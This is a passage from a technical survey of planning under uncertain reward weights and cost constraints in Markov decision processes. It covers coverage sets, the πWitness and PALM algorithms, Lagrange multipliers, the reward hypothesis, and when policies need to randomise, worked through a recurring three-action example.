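| 4 | 10.2 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 707 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 5,514 | 22 hours |

The number of states mattered much less. With a reward of two terms, the mean number of policies rose from 3.5 at 4 states to 11.3 at 64. Regan and Boutilier call this reward two-dimensional, but it has four unknown values, so it corresponds to the second row of the table, where the mean was 10.2.

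A likely reason is that return vectors have one entry per unknown reward value, however many states there are. Extra states add policies, but most of the new policies' return vectors fall inside the same low-dimensional polytope. An extra unknown reward value adds a dimension, so the polytope can have many more corners. The standard deviations are large, so two problems of the same size can need very different numbers of policies.

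*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* reports a mean of 10,697 policies for 64 states and four reward dimensions, about a thousand times as many as in the second row. The two papers probably count dimensions differently. If each of the four dimensions is a term with two unknown values, the mean should be compared with the 6,116 policies in the last row.

### Finding every policy on the list

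Regan and Boutilier's algorithm, πWitness, starts with one policy that is optimal for an arbitrary weighting. For each policy found so far, it considers every state $s$ and action $a$ and makes one small change: if the run starts in $s$, the agent takes $a$ first and then follows the old policy. Let $J^{s:a}$ be the return vector after this change. The algorithm then solves

$$\text{maximise } \delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta\le w\cdot\big(J^{s:a}-J(\pi')\big)\ \text{ for every } \pi' \text{ found so far},\quad w\in W.$$

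If $\delta$ is positive, the changed policy beats every policy on the list at the weights $w$. These weights are a "witness" that the list is incomplete. The algorithm solves the MDP at $w$, adds the optimal policy to the list and continues. It stops when no change to any policy on the list has a witness.

If the agent has some chance of starting in every state, the algorithm cannot stop before its list covers every weighting. Suppose the list is incomplete, so that at some weighting $w$ even the best policy on the list, $\pi$, is not optimal. By a standard result about MDPs, any policy that is not optimal can be improved by changing its first action in some state. The changed policy is better than $\pi$ at $w$, and therefore better than everything else on the list, so $w$ is a witness.

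In the three-action example without its budget, a planner that starts with weights (1, 0) finds $a_1$. Playing $a_2$ once and then $a_1$ forever is better than always playing $a_1$ whenever $w_1$ is below 1/2, so the weights (0, 1) are a witness and the planner adds $a_2$. Playing $a_3$ first and then $a_1$ or $a_2$ never beats both $a_1$ and $a_2$, so the search ends with two policies.

Regan and Boutilier adapted πWitness from an algorithm for agents that cannot fully observe their state. Roijers and colleagues explain the connection. If a single objective is the true one but the agent does not know which, the probabilities it assigns to the objectives play the same role as reward weights.

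The running time of πWitness is polynomial in the number of policies it finds, but each linear program gets larger as the list of policies grows. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* avoids this by computing the region of weightings where each policy is optimal. A policy is optimal exactly where changing the action in any single state does not improve it, which gives at most $|S||A|$ linear inequalities. The algorithm crosses each side of the region and solves the MDP on the other side. Its linear programs do not involve the other policies on the list, so the total time grows linearly with the number of policies.

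### Leaving policies out

A planner can also stop early and keep an incomplete list $C'$. Its error is the largest loss at any weighting:

$$\varepsilon(C')=\max_{w\in W}\Big[V(w)-\max_{\pi\in C'} w\cdot J(\pi)\Big].$$

In Wang's example, leaving out the third action gives an error of 0.1, at equal weights.

Regan and Boutilier prove that if the opponent may choose competitors only from $C'$, the calculated minimax regret is too low by at most $\varepsilon$, and the resulting policy's true maximum regret exceeds the minimum by at most $2\varepsilon$. The second bound falls to $\varepsilon$ if the planner's own policy need not come from $C'$. Restricting the opponent lowers every policy's maximum regret by between 0 and $\varepsilon$. The policy with the lowest maximum regret against the restricted opponent therefore has a true maximum regret at most $\varepsilon$ above its calculated value,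 which is itself no higher than the true minimax regret.

They tested incomplete lists on random MDPs with five actions and six unknown reward values, with 30 runs for each problem size. The error in minimax regret fell below 2% after 500 policies with 256 states, and after 300 policies with 128 states. Finding the first 500 policies for the larger problems took just under two hours on average, but a planner has to do this only once. Each minimax-regret calculation then took less than 0.4 seconds, fast enough to use while questioning a user. In informal experiments, the error fell much faster when πWitness first examined changes to the policies that had improved the list most.

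πWitness gives no upper bound on $\varepsilon$ while it runs. A year later, Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, gave an algorithm that does. The current list divides the weight set into regions according to which of its policies is best. Within a region, the error is a convex function minus a linear one, so it is largest at a corner. The algorithm checks those corners and adds the optimal policy for the worst one. On 128-state problems, the error fell to well under 1% of its initial value after 500 policies and to nearly 0.1% after 2,000.

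The list can also change as the designer learns about the rewards. Regan and Boutilier tested this on a model of a system that prompts a person with dementia through a task such as hand-washing, with 12 unknown reward values. The initial list held less than 5% of the policies that could be optimal. When the list stayed fixed, the bound on regret stalled at about 18% of its starting level after roughly 40 questions. When the program used the ten seconds before each answer to remove policies that were no longer optimal for any possible reward and add new ones, the bound reached zero after about 60 questions.

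### A grid of weightings

A planner can also guarantee a small error without searching for policies one by one. Suppose all rewards are between 0 and 1, and let $\pi_w$ be an optimal policy at $w$. If the true weights are $w$ but the agent runs the policy for nearby weights $w'$, it loses

$$V(w)-w\cdot J(\pi_{w'})\ \le\ (w-w')\cdot\big(J(\pi_w)-J(\pi_{w'})\big)\ \le\ \|w-w'\|_1,$$

where $\|w-w'\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the weights. The first inequality holds because $\pi_{w'}$ is optimal at $w'$, so $w'\cdot(J(\pi_{w'})-J(\pi_w))$ is at least zero and adding it to the left side cannot reduce it. The second holds because no entry of a normalised return vector can differ by more than 1 between policies. For plain discounted totals, the bound is multiplied by the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. Wang uses the same factor to bound how fast the best return changes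 with the weights.

The loss can equal the bound. If two actions have reward pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both are optimal at the weights (0.5, 0.5). If the planner stores the first action and the true weights are (0.4, 0.6), the agent earns 0.4 instead of 0.6. The loss of 0.2 equals the distance between the two weightings.

The planner can therefore solve the MDP on a grid and use the policy for the nearest grid point. Let the grid contain every weighting of $m$ objectives whose weights are multiples of $1/k$. Careful rounding moves any weighting by at most $m/(2k)$, so $k=m/(2\varepsilon)$ guarantees a loss of at most $\varepsilon$. The grid has $\binom{k+m-1}{m-1}$ points. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, that gives:

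| Objectives | $k$ | Weightings to solve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 15 | 136 |
| 4 | 20 | 1,771 |
| 5 | 25 | 23,751 |
| 10 | 50 | about 12.6 billion |

These numbers do not depend on the number of states or actions, but they grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

Wang shows that the number of weightings needed grows polynomially with the number of objectives, $m$, when $m is very large. The proof is based on drawing $k$ objectives at random, with probabilities given by $w$, and averaging their rewards. If $k$ is at least $\log(4|S||A|)/(2\eta^2)$, there is a positive chance that the average is within $\eta$ of the true weighted reward for every state and action. Some choice of $k$ objectives must therefore be this accurate, and planning for their average loses at most $2\eta$. At most $m^k$ weightings are needed, which is polynomial in $m$ because $k$ does not depend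 on $m$. But with 20 states, 4 actions and a permitted loss of 0.1, $k$ is 1,154, which is smaller than $m/(2\varepsilon)$ only above 230 objectives. The result is more useful for bounding how much data a learner needs than for listing policies.

### Small portfolios

Neighbouring weightings often share a good policy, so most grid points add nothing. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) uses this for language models, where solving one weighting can mean training a model. Its algorithm, PALM, builds a grid that is finer for small weights, solves only the points it has to and then discards redundant policies.

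PALM skips solving the problem at a weighting $w$ if its upper and lower bounds on $V(w)$ are close enough. The lower bound is the best return at $w$ of any policy found so far. The upper bound is an average of the values of $V$ at surrounding weightings, which works because $V$ is convex. In the three-action example without its budget, solving (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives $V=3$ at both. At (1/2, 1/2) the upper bound is 3 and the lower bound is 1.5, so the planner has to solve the problem there too. The solution gives $V=1.5$, and the bounds then agree everywhere.

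PALM has a guarantee on both error and size. Let $\zeta$ and $\tau$ be tolerances between 0 and 1, and let $R$ be the largest total, over the $m$ objectives, of a policy's absolute expected rewards. If the best return is never negative, then for every weighting the portfolio contains a policy that earns at least

$$(1-2\zeta)\,V(w)-3m\tau R,$$

and it holds at most $m\big(2+\tfrac{6}{\zeta}\log\tfrac1\tau\big)^{m-1}$ policies. This is the version without a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The worst-case size is very large: for four objectives, $\zeta=0.1$ and $\tau=0.01$, it is about 86 million, even though the permitted loss is 20% plus $0.12R$.

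In practice, the portfolios were small. On a task with four reward measures and a grid of 14,911 weightings, PALM trained 11 or 12 models and kept five. Its portfolios had a smaller worst-case error than portfolios of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weightings, except in a few cases at small sizes. The comparison matched the number of policies kept rather than the number trained, so PALM had the advantage of choosing from more models. Kim and colleagues measured error on a sample of weightings. They measured it relative to what the same training method could achieve, because the true optimum for a language model is unknown.

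One example shows how evenly spaced weights can produce redundant policies. Asked about killing rabbits for fun, the model with weights (0.5, 0.5) gave almost the same answer as the one with weights (0, 1). PALM instead chose weights of about (0.70, 0.30), which produced an answer unlike those at either extreme.

### When no finite list is exact

The proof of finiteness requires finitely many deterministic policies. With continuous actions, there may be infinitely many, and each may be needed. Hayes and colleagues mention wind turbines, where an action is the angle of the rotor. Suppose an agent chooses an angle $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees and receives the reward pair $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$. The best angle is the direction of the weight vector, so each weighting has a different optimal angle and no finite list covers them all. But five angles spaced 22.5 degrees apart are enough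 to come within 2% of the best return for every weighting, because one of them is always within 11.25 degrees of the best angle.

A penalty on the policy can have the same effect even with finitely many actions. Park and colleagues' entropy term and the penalty that keeps a language model close to a reference model both make the optimal action probabilities change continuously with the weights. $V$ is then no longer a maximum of finitely many linear functions, but the grid bound still holds because the penalties cancel in its derivation.

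The coverage set may not contain the best policy for a user with nonlinear preferences. For example, a user who values only the smaller of the two expected returns needs the even mixture of $a_1$ and $a_2$, which is not in the set. A user who wants the first return to be twice the second needs a different mixture. Roijers and colleagues show that mixtures of the set's members are enough for any utility that never falls when an expected return rises. The planner still has to calculate the right proportions for each user.

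Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, give a short approximate list for one family of nonlinear utilities. Each objective is the reward of a different person or group, and a parameter $p$ controls how much the utility favours the worst-off. At $p=1$ it is the average of their returns, at $p=0$ the geometric mean, and at $p=-\infty$ the smallest return. If every reward is positive and the largest possible reward is $\kappa$ times the smallest, the number of policies needed to reach at least a share $\alpha$ of the best utility for every $p$ up to 1 is on the order of

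$$\frac{\ln\kappa}{\ln(1/\alpha)}.$$

For $\kappa=10$ and $\alpha=0.9$ this is about 22, up to a constant factor, and it does not depend on the number of people. A given policy's utility never falls as $p$ rises, so the policy that is optimal at one value of $p$ can fall below the share $\alpha$ of the best achievable utility only after that best utility has grown by a factor of $1/\alpha$. The best utility can grow by a factor of at most $\kappa$ in total, so this can happen only a limited number of times.

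Kim and colleagues tested the method on driving a taxi, allocating aid after a disaster and choosing whom health workers should call in an Indian maternal-health programme. In each case they chose the portfolio from a finite set of policies they had already trained. Ten policies or fewer were enough to come within about 1% of the best available utility. For disaster aid, four policies reached at least 99.8% of that utility for every $p$ tested, compared with 88.8% for four policies optimised at random values of $p$.

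Mixtures may not help if the user cares about what happens in each run rather than on average. An agent that chooses between $a_1$ and $a_2$ by a single coin toss leaves one objective with nothing in every run, whereas always playing $a_3$ gives each objective 1. The best action can also depend on the past. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, an agent can finish a run by adding (4, 4) or (0, 5) to its totals, and only the smaller total counts. If its totals are (3, 3), it should choose (4, 4) and finish with (7, 7). If they are (5, 0), it should choose (0, 5), because the smaller total is then 5, compared with 4 if it chooses (4, 4).

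Randomising may also be unacceptable. Roijers and colleagues point out that choosing a patient's therapy by coin toss could be unethical. Ruling out randomisation does not reduce the best achievable value with linear weights, but it matters with nonlinear preferences, since a user might prefer the (1, 1) of $a_3$ to either (3, 0) or (0, 3). The planner then needs the Pareto front of deterministic policies.

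That front can include policies with memory. An agent that alternates between $a_1$ and $a_2$, starting with $a_1$, has the normalised return vector

$$\Big(\frac{3}{1+\gamma},\ \frac{3\gamma}{1+\gamma}\Big),$$

which is about (1.58, 1.42) when $\gamma=0.9$. It beats $a_3$ on both measures whenever $\gamma$ is above 1/2, without any randomness. Other fixed schedules of $a_1$ and $a_2$ can then reach every point between (3, 0) and (0, 3), so the front is infinite even though the problem has one state and three actions.

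## How constraints change the set of candidates

A cost budget changes which policies a planner needs to store. In the three-action example without a budget, always playing $a_1$ and always playing $a_2$ together cover every weighting. When the average cost may be at most 0.4, always playing $a_1$ is no longer allowed, and the coverage set has three members:

| Weight $w_1$ | Best policy within the budget | Return vector | Lagrange multiplier |
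|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | always $a_2$ | (0, 3) | 0 |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | $a_1$ with probability 0.4, $a_2$ with 0.6 | (1.2, 1.8) | $6w_1-3$ |
| 2/3 to 1 | $a_1$ with probability 0.4, $a_3$ with 0.6 | (1.8, 0.6) | $3w_1-1$ |

Always playing $a_3$, the fourth corner of the feasible region, earns 1 at every weighting. The best feasible return is always at least 1.4, so this policy is never optimal.

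Two of the three candidate policies randomise. A planner who requires a policy that always takes the same action in a given state can choose only $a_2$ or $a_3$. The better of these is optimal up to $w_1=1/2$, but beyond that its shortfall grows with $w_1$. At the weights (1, 0), the shortfall is 0.8, because $a_3$ earns 1 and the best mixture earns 1.8.

### How much randomising a budget requires

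The corners of the occupancy polytope are deterministic policies. A budget adds a flat boundary that cuts through the polytope and creates a new corner wherever it crosses an edge. Each new corner is a mixture of the two deterministic policies at the ends of that edge.

With $K$ budgets, each corner $\mu$ of the feasible region lies in a face of the occupancy polytope with at most $K$ dimensions. If the smallest face containing $\mu$ had more dimensions than there are budgets that hold with equality at $\mu$, then $\mu$ could move slightly both ways along some line in the face without changing any of those costs. It would then be the midpoint of two feasible points and so not a corner. By Carathéodory's theorem, every point in a face with at most $K$ dimensions is a weighted average of at most $K+1$ of its corners, so for one known weighting the planner never needs to mix more than $K+1$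 deterministic policies.

Sun and Pappas (2026), in *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage*, prove a sharper bound for long-run averages and credit the classical one to a 1989 paper by K. W. Ross. In their problem, several sensors share one radio channel, with a cap on how often each sensor may transmit and another on total transmissions. With two sensors there are three caps, so the classical bound is four policies. But total transmissions are the sum of the two sensors' transmissions, so only two of the caps are independent and three policies are enough.

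A single policy also randomises little. At a corner of a linear program, the number of positive variables is at most the number of equations plus binding inequalities. With 20 states and one budget, at most 21 state-action frequencies are positive. Every visited state needs at least one positive frequency, so the agent randomises in at most one state, between two actions.

Sometimes the agent doesn't need to randomise at all. If the state includes a continuously varying quantity, such as a temperature, the agent can use it as the source of chance and play $a_1$ whenever the reading is in the lowest 40% of its distribution. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) proves that deterministic policies are enough in such models, which are called atomless. Dufour (2025), in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering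 policies*, also covers models that are not atomless. In those models, a corner under $d$ constraints corresponds to a policy that chooses among at most $d+1$ actions in each state.

### An old coverage set can fail

If a budget is added after a planner has computed a coverage set, mixing the set's members to meet the budget can earn much less than the best attainable reward. In the example, the old set contains $a_1$ and $a_2$. At the weights (1, 0), the best mixture of these two within the budget plays $a_1$ 40% of the time and earns 1.2, although 1.8 is attainable.

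The missing policy is $a_3$. Without a budget, it was redundant because $a_1$ or $a_2$ was better at every weighting. With a budget, the agent cannot take $a_1$ in 60% of steps and needs an action that uses little of the budget. At the weights (1, 0), $a_3$ earns 1 in each of those steps and $a_2$ earns nothing. The old set, which lacks $a_3$, gives a lower return than the full set once $w_1$ exceeds 2/3.

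Limiting the planner to the list can even leave it with no feasible policy. If $a_2$ also had a cost of 1, every mixture of $a_1$ and $a_2$ would have a cost of 1, which is over the cap of 0.4. Always playing $a_3$ would still be feasible, but it is not on the list.

### Covering weights and multipliers together

The remedy is to treat each cost as an extra objective before pruning the list. Let $c(\pi)$ be the vector of a policy's expected costs. A joint coverage set $C$ contains, for every $w\in W$ and every vector of multipliers $\lambda\ge0$, a policy that maximises

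$$w\cdot J(\pi)-\lambda\cdot c(\pi).$$

Each of these problems is an ordinary MDP with a single reward, so a finite list of deterministic policies is again enough. In the example, $a_3$ now belongs on the list because, at the weights (1, 0) with a multiplier of 3, it is worth 1, while $a_1$ and $a_2$ are each worth 0.

If the weight set $W$ is a convex polytope, any policy $\pi$ can be replaced by a single mixture of members of $C$ that earns at least as much as $\pi$ at every weighting in $W$ and has no cost higher than the corresponding cost of $\pi$.

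To prove this, represent each policy by the point $(J,c)$. The mixtures of members fill a polytope. Let $D$ be the set of all points $(x,y)$ that are at least as good as $\pi$, meaning that $w\cdot x\ge w\cdot J(\pi)$ for every $w\in W$ and $y_k\le c_k(\pi)$ for every cost $k$. If the claim were false, the polytope and $D$ would have no point in common. Both are closed and convex, and the polytope is bounded, so a hyperplane would separate them with room to spare. There would be vectors $u$ and $\lambda$ and a number $\varepsilon>0$ with

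$$u\cdot J(\pi')-\lambda\cdot c(\pi')+\varepsilon\ \le\ u\cdot x-\lambda\cdot y$$

for every member $\pi'$ and every point $(x,y)$ in $D$.

A point in $D$ stays in $D$ however much its costs fall. No entry of $\lambda$ can therefore be negative, because the right side would then fall without limit. The point also stays in $D$ if it moves any distance in a direction that does not lower the return under any weighting in $W$. By Farkas' lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, $u$ must then equal $\tau w$ for some weighting $w$ in $W$ and some $\tau\ge0$.

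If $\tau$ is positive, we can divide the inequality by $\tau$ and put $\pi$'s point on the right side. Every member then does worse than $\pi$ at the weights $w$ and multipliers $\lambda/\tau$, which contradicts the definition of a joint coverage set.

If $\tau$ is zero, the inequality concerns only costs, and $\lambda\cdot c(\pi')$ exceeds $\lambda\cdot c(\pi)$ by at least $\varepsilon$ for every member. Now choose any weighting $w$ and the much larger multipliers $N\lambda$. Some member $\pi'$ is optimal there, so

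$$w\cdot\big(J(\pi')-J(\pi)\big)\ \ge\ N\lambda\cdot\big(c(\pi')-c(\pi)\big)\ \ge\ N\varepsilon.$$

Returns are bounded, so this is impossible when $N$ is large enough. The claim follows.

If $\pi$ meets the budgets, so does the mixture that replaces it. The mixture's reward is at least as high as $\pi$'s at every weighting, so its worst-case reward is no lower and its regret is no higher at any weighting. Replacing a maximin policy therefore gives another maximin policy, and the same holds for minimax-regret policies, so at least one policy of each kind is a mixture of members of $C$.

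In the example, the maximin policy plays all three actions and guarantees 1.4, while mixtures of $a_1$ and $a_2$ guarantee at most 1.2. The minimax-regret policy uses only $a_1$ and $a_2$, so a planner with the old list could in principle find it. But that planner would take the benchmark on the first measure to be 1.2 instead of 1.8, and balancing the regrets would then lead it to play $a_1$ 20% of the time. It would calculate a maximum regret of 0.6, but the policy's true maximum regret is 1.2, and the best achievable is 0.9.

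These robust policies can mix more than $K+1$ members. The limit is $K$ plus the number of corners of the weight set, which follows from counting the positive variables in the linear programs. The example has one budget and two corners, and its maximin policy reaches this limit by mixing three members.

A joint coverage set does not depend on the size of the budgets. If the cap rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the same three actions still suffice, mixed in different proportions. *A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar idea to robots. Its framework, LP3, treats the reward and the costs as separate objectives and learns which preference over them makes the policy meet the constraints. One version learns a set of policies that satisfy constraints, for designers who do not know the exact limit in advance. Sun and Pappas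 prove that, for a single known objective, finitely many deterministic policies cover all possible multipliers. The joint argument extends this result to unknown reward weights.

The drawback of the extra generality is that each cost adds a dimension, and the list of policies can grow steeply with the number of dimensions. Redundant budgets need not add dimensions, however. In the sensor network, only the sum of the global multiplier and a sensor's own multiplier affects the best schedule, so two sensors with three caps need only two multipliers. When Sun and Pappas raised one sensor's cap past a critical level, that sensor's multiplier dropped from 3.86 to 0 and the global one rose from 0 to 3.86, leaving the sum unchanged.

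The planner can also limit the range of multipliers if the budgets are known. Suppose some policy $\pi_0$ stays below every budget by at least $\sigma$. The optimal multipliers at weights $w$ then satisfy

$$\sum_k\lambda_k\ \le\ \frac{V(w)-w\cdot J(\pi_0)}{\sigma},$$

which is the reward version of a bound that Sun and Pappas use. In the example, always playing $a_3$ leaves 0.4 of the budget unused, so at the weights (1, 0) the multiplier is at most $(1.8-1)/0.4=2$. The planner should search slightly beyond the bound. At a multiplier of exactly 2, $a_1$ and $a_3$ tie, and a list that stops there might contain only $a_1$.

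### Why no single reward picks out the constrained optimum

A Lagrange multiplier turns a budget into a penalty, but running ordinary reinforcement learning on the penalised reward fails even with the right multiplier, as Csaba Szepesvári explains in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. The reward hypothesis, due to Richard Sutton, is that every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of one reward signal.

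Szepesvári uses a two-state process in which an agent on the left can stay or go right. Going right earns 1 on the first measure and −1 on the second. Staying on the left earns 0 on both, and an agent that starts on the right earns 1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the expected total on the second measure must be at least 0. If the agent starts on the left 80% of the time, its best memoryless policy is to stay there with probability 0.75. This policy earns an expected 0.4 on the first measure. Always staying earns an expected 0.2, and always going right violates the constraint.

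Adding $\lambda$ times the second measure to the reward makes going right from the left state worth $1-\lambda$ and staying worth 0. The agent always goes right if $\lambda$ is below 1 and always stays if it is above 1. At exactly 1, the correct multiplier, every policy is optimal, so maximizing this reward does not single out the policy of staying 75% of the time.

An MDP with a single reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, so a policy that has to randomise can never be the only optimum, whatever reward is chosen for the same states and actions. If a mixture of policies is optimal for some reward, so is each policy in it. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) proves this for a related control problem, where an optimal mixture contains only policies that are optimal at the same multiplier.

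*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) uses the same process to point out that the right probability also depends on where the agent starts. If the agent starts on the left only 60% of the time, it should stay there with probability 1/3.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a more natural example. A robot moves between a base and two regions, and must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much as possible at the base. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return. Choosing between the two available moves with a fair coin solves the problem. But if the robot maximizes a fixed reward for each place, it either spends half its time at the base or stays in one region forever, unless all three rewards are equal, in which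 case all policies tie.

Their solution is to let the multipliers change while the robot is working. During training, the agent learns a policy that takes the current multipliers as an input, which in effect stores a joint coverage set in one network. During use, the multiplier for a region rises while the robot is behind on its visits there and falls when it is ahead:

$$\lambda_i\ \leftarrow\ \max\Big(0,\ \lambda_i-\eta\,(\text{recent share of time in region } i-\text{required share})\Big).$$

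The robot switches between policies, none of which solves the task by itself. The team proves that the long-run shares meet the requirements with probability 1, and that the expected long-run reward is within a constant times $\eta$ of the best possible. They also tested the method on a task with four regions, where the requirements were 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the robot's time. All 100 runs, each of 200,000 steps, met all four requirements.

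The counterexamples to the reward hypothesis rule out only a single reward defined on the original states. An agent whose state also records how far behind it is on its constraints can still behave correctly while maximising a weighted reward at each moment.

### Stating thresholds instead of weights

A designer who doesn't know the weights may still know what level of each measure is good enough. Suppose the designer in the three-action example requires at least 1.5 on the second measure and maximizes the first. The best policy plays $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ with probabilities 0.4, 0.45 and 0.15, which gives the return vector (1.35, 1.5). This policy is optimal only at the weights (2/3, 1/3), where every point on the budget edge is equally good. The policy moves smoothly along the edge as the threshold changes, instead of jumping from one corner to the next as it does when the weights change.

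Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, criticise weighted sums for this reason. They cite a 2022 proof by Lu and colleagues that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum if policies may randomise, and they show that this fails for deterministic policies. Even when policies may randomise, a designer has little control over which of the tied policies is selected. Qiu and colleagues prefer Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted gap between an objective's best value and the value achieved. If the weights are equal and every reward weighting is possible, this is the minimax-regret problem.

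Thresholds have also replaced weights in training language models. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. Two automatic scores measured how similar each reply was to a reference reply and how well it matched that reply's intent. According to a separate evaluation, raising either score improved the replies at first and then made them worse. The team located these turning points and used them as thresholds. The model had to reach each threshold while staying as close as possible to its original behaviour, and the training procedure adjusted the multipliers during training.

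Two versions of this method beat training with fixed weights, even though the team tuned the weights over ten runs, the same number it used to find the thresholds. The better version was also more stable when training lasted three times as long. Thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results, so the designer still has to choose numbers carefully. To find the thresholds, the team needed access to the evaluation it ultimately cared about, which was an average of other automatic measures, not human ratings. The experiments also used only two scores. Kim and colleagues' PALM instead keeps the weights and trains several models to choose from.

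A threshold is more useful than a weight when it represents something outside the model, such as a legal limit on emissions. If nobody can say why the threshold should be 1.5 and not 1.4, the designer has only moved the uncertainty from the weights to the thresholds. A joint coverage set also helps with this uncertainty if the thresholded measure is one of its objectives, because the set then covers every threshold level.

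### Budgets that hold only on average

A mixture can meet a budget in expectation and still exceed it in many runs. Suppose the agent in the example chooses randomly at the start between playing $a_1$ forever, with probability 0.4, and playing $a_3$ forever, with probability 0.6. The expected cost is 0.4, but in 40% of runs the cost is 1, two and a half times the cap. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) defines its mixing policies by this kind of initial draw. Sun and Pappas also implement their optimal schedule with a single draw, so a sensor could in some runs transmit above its cap indefinitely.

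In the example, the cost varies much less between runs if the agent draws a new action at every step. With $\gamma=0.9$, the standard deviation of a run's normalised cost is 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the initial draw. With $\gamma=0.99$, it is 0.035. A deterministic policy with memory can remove the variation completely. If $\gamma=0.9$ and the agent plays $a_1$ in the first four steps and the seventh, and $a_3$ otherwise, its cost is 0.397 in every run. At the weights (1, 0), it earns 1.794, almost the full 1.8. In larger problems, randomness in the environment can still put individual runs over the budget.

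Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' changing multipliers also work within each run, but they guarantee that the constraints are met only in the long run and allow temporary violations. Another approach adds the budget used so far to the state. In Sootla and colleagues' 2022 version, the reward becomes minus infinity once the agent exceeds the budget, so a policy with a finite expected return almost never exceeds it. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) replaces the infinite penalty with a bounded one, which makes it possible to bound both the reward lost and the amount of violation during learning.

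A designer can also require the expected remaining cost to stay within the remaining budget after every possible history. Randomising then has no advantage, because each branch of a random choice has to satisfy the requirement separately, so the agent can take the best branch. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses this argument to prove that some deterministic policy is optimal, even for agents that cannot fully observe the state. That policy may depend on the whole history.

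### Insisting on deterministic policies

Some designers will not accept any randomisation. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Szepesvári says that a company whose website randomly chooses what each customer sees will find its decisions hard to explain.

Finding the best deterministic policy under a constraint can be computationally hard. Suppose an agent passes a series of items, each with a value and a weight, and must take or leave each one. Finding the best deterministic policy under a weight limit is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. The problem becomes easy if the agent can randomise, because it can take the items with the most value per unit of weight and choose at random whether to take the last one, which doesn't quite fit. With one budget, the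 policy only has to randomise in the state where it meets that item.

With two constraints, it can be hard to find any feasible deterministic policy. Szepesvári's proof uses a map of $N$ towns connected by one-way roads. The agent earns 1 each time it leaves its starting town. If it always takes the same road out of each town and returns to the start every $m$ steps, its discounted total is $1/(1-\gamma^m)$. One constraint requires the total to be at least $1/(1-\gamma^N)$, and the other requires it to be at most that. A deterministic memoryless policy satisfies both only if it visits every town once before returning, and deciding whether such a tour exists is NP-hard.

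McMahan's 2024 algorithm finds approximate solutions to problems with one constraint. For each state, it calculates the lowest cost at which the agent can guarantee a given return. When the agent acts, it sets a target return for each state that might come next. Choosing these targets is a knapsack problem, so the algorithm rounds the returns to a manageable number of levels. It runs in polynomial time and produces a policy that stays within the budget, with a return as close as the designer wishes to that of the best deterministic policy. The method works for limits on expected cost, the total cost of every run, or the running total at every moment.

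*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) extends this to several constraints, if the agent may exceed each limit by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The resulting policy's return is at least that of the best deterministic policy within the original limits. No efficient method can rule out violations unless P = NP, because even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard. The running time is polynomial only for a fixed number of constraints, since each additional constraint raises the exponents on the numbers of states and steps. A planner could tighten the limits by $\varepsilon$ beforehand so that the policy meets the original ones, but the tightened problem may have no solution.

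A joint coverage set can omit the best policy for a planner who rules out mixing. Suppose three actions have rewards 0, 1 and 3 and costs 0, 0.4 and 1. Under a cap of 0.4, the second is the best single action. But no multiplier makes it optimal, because playing the third action 40% of the time and the first otherwise has the same expected cost and a higher expected reward of 1.2. A joint coverage set can therefore leave out the second action.

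### Unknown weights inside the cost

The cost may itself be a weighted sum with unknown weights, such as wear plus noise. Let $c(\pi)$ now list the components separately, and let $U$ be the set of possible cost weights $v$. A policy is safe if

$$v\cdot c(\pi)\le b\quad\text{for every } v\in U.$$

As with reward weights in the maximin program, only the corners of $U$ matter, so the planner replaces the single budget constraint with one inequality per corner. If $U$ has too many corners but can be described by a few inequalities $Gv\le h$, duality again helps, since the policy is safe exactly when some vector $y\ge0$ satisfies $G^\top y=c(\pi)$ and $h\cdot y\le b$. These conditions are also linear in the occupancy measure. Operations researchers call the resulting problem a robust linear program.

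Suppose $a_1$ in the example causes one unit of wear and $a_3$ one unit of noise, and the designer knows only that the two cost weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The worst cases put all the weight on wear or all of it on noise, so $a_1$ and $a_3$ can each have a probability of at most 0.4. At the reward weights (1, 0), the best policy plays $a_1$ and $a_3$ 40% of the time each and $a_2$ the remaining 20%, and earns 1.6. The two corners of $U$ act as two budgets, so the $K+1$ bound allows the policy to mix three actions.

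Caution sacrifices a lot of reward here. If both cost weights are 1/2, an agent that knows this can play $a_1$ 80% of the time and earn 2.4. To prepare for that case, the planner can treat wear and noise as separate objectives in the joint coverage set, because multiplying a vector of cost weights by a multiplier gives another vector of multipliers. For minimax regret, the designer must also decide whether the informed planner used as the benchmark knows the cost weights or only the reward weights.

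### When the dynamics are uncertain

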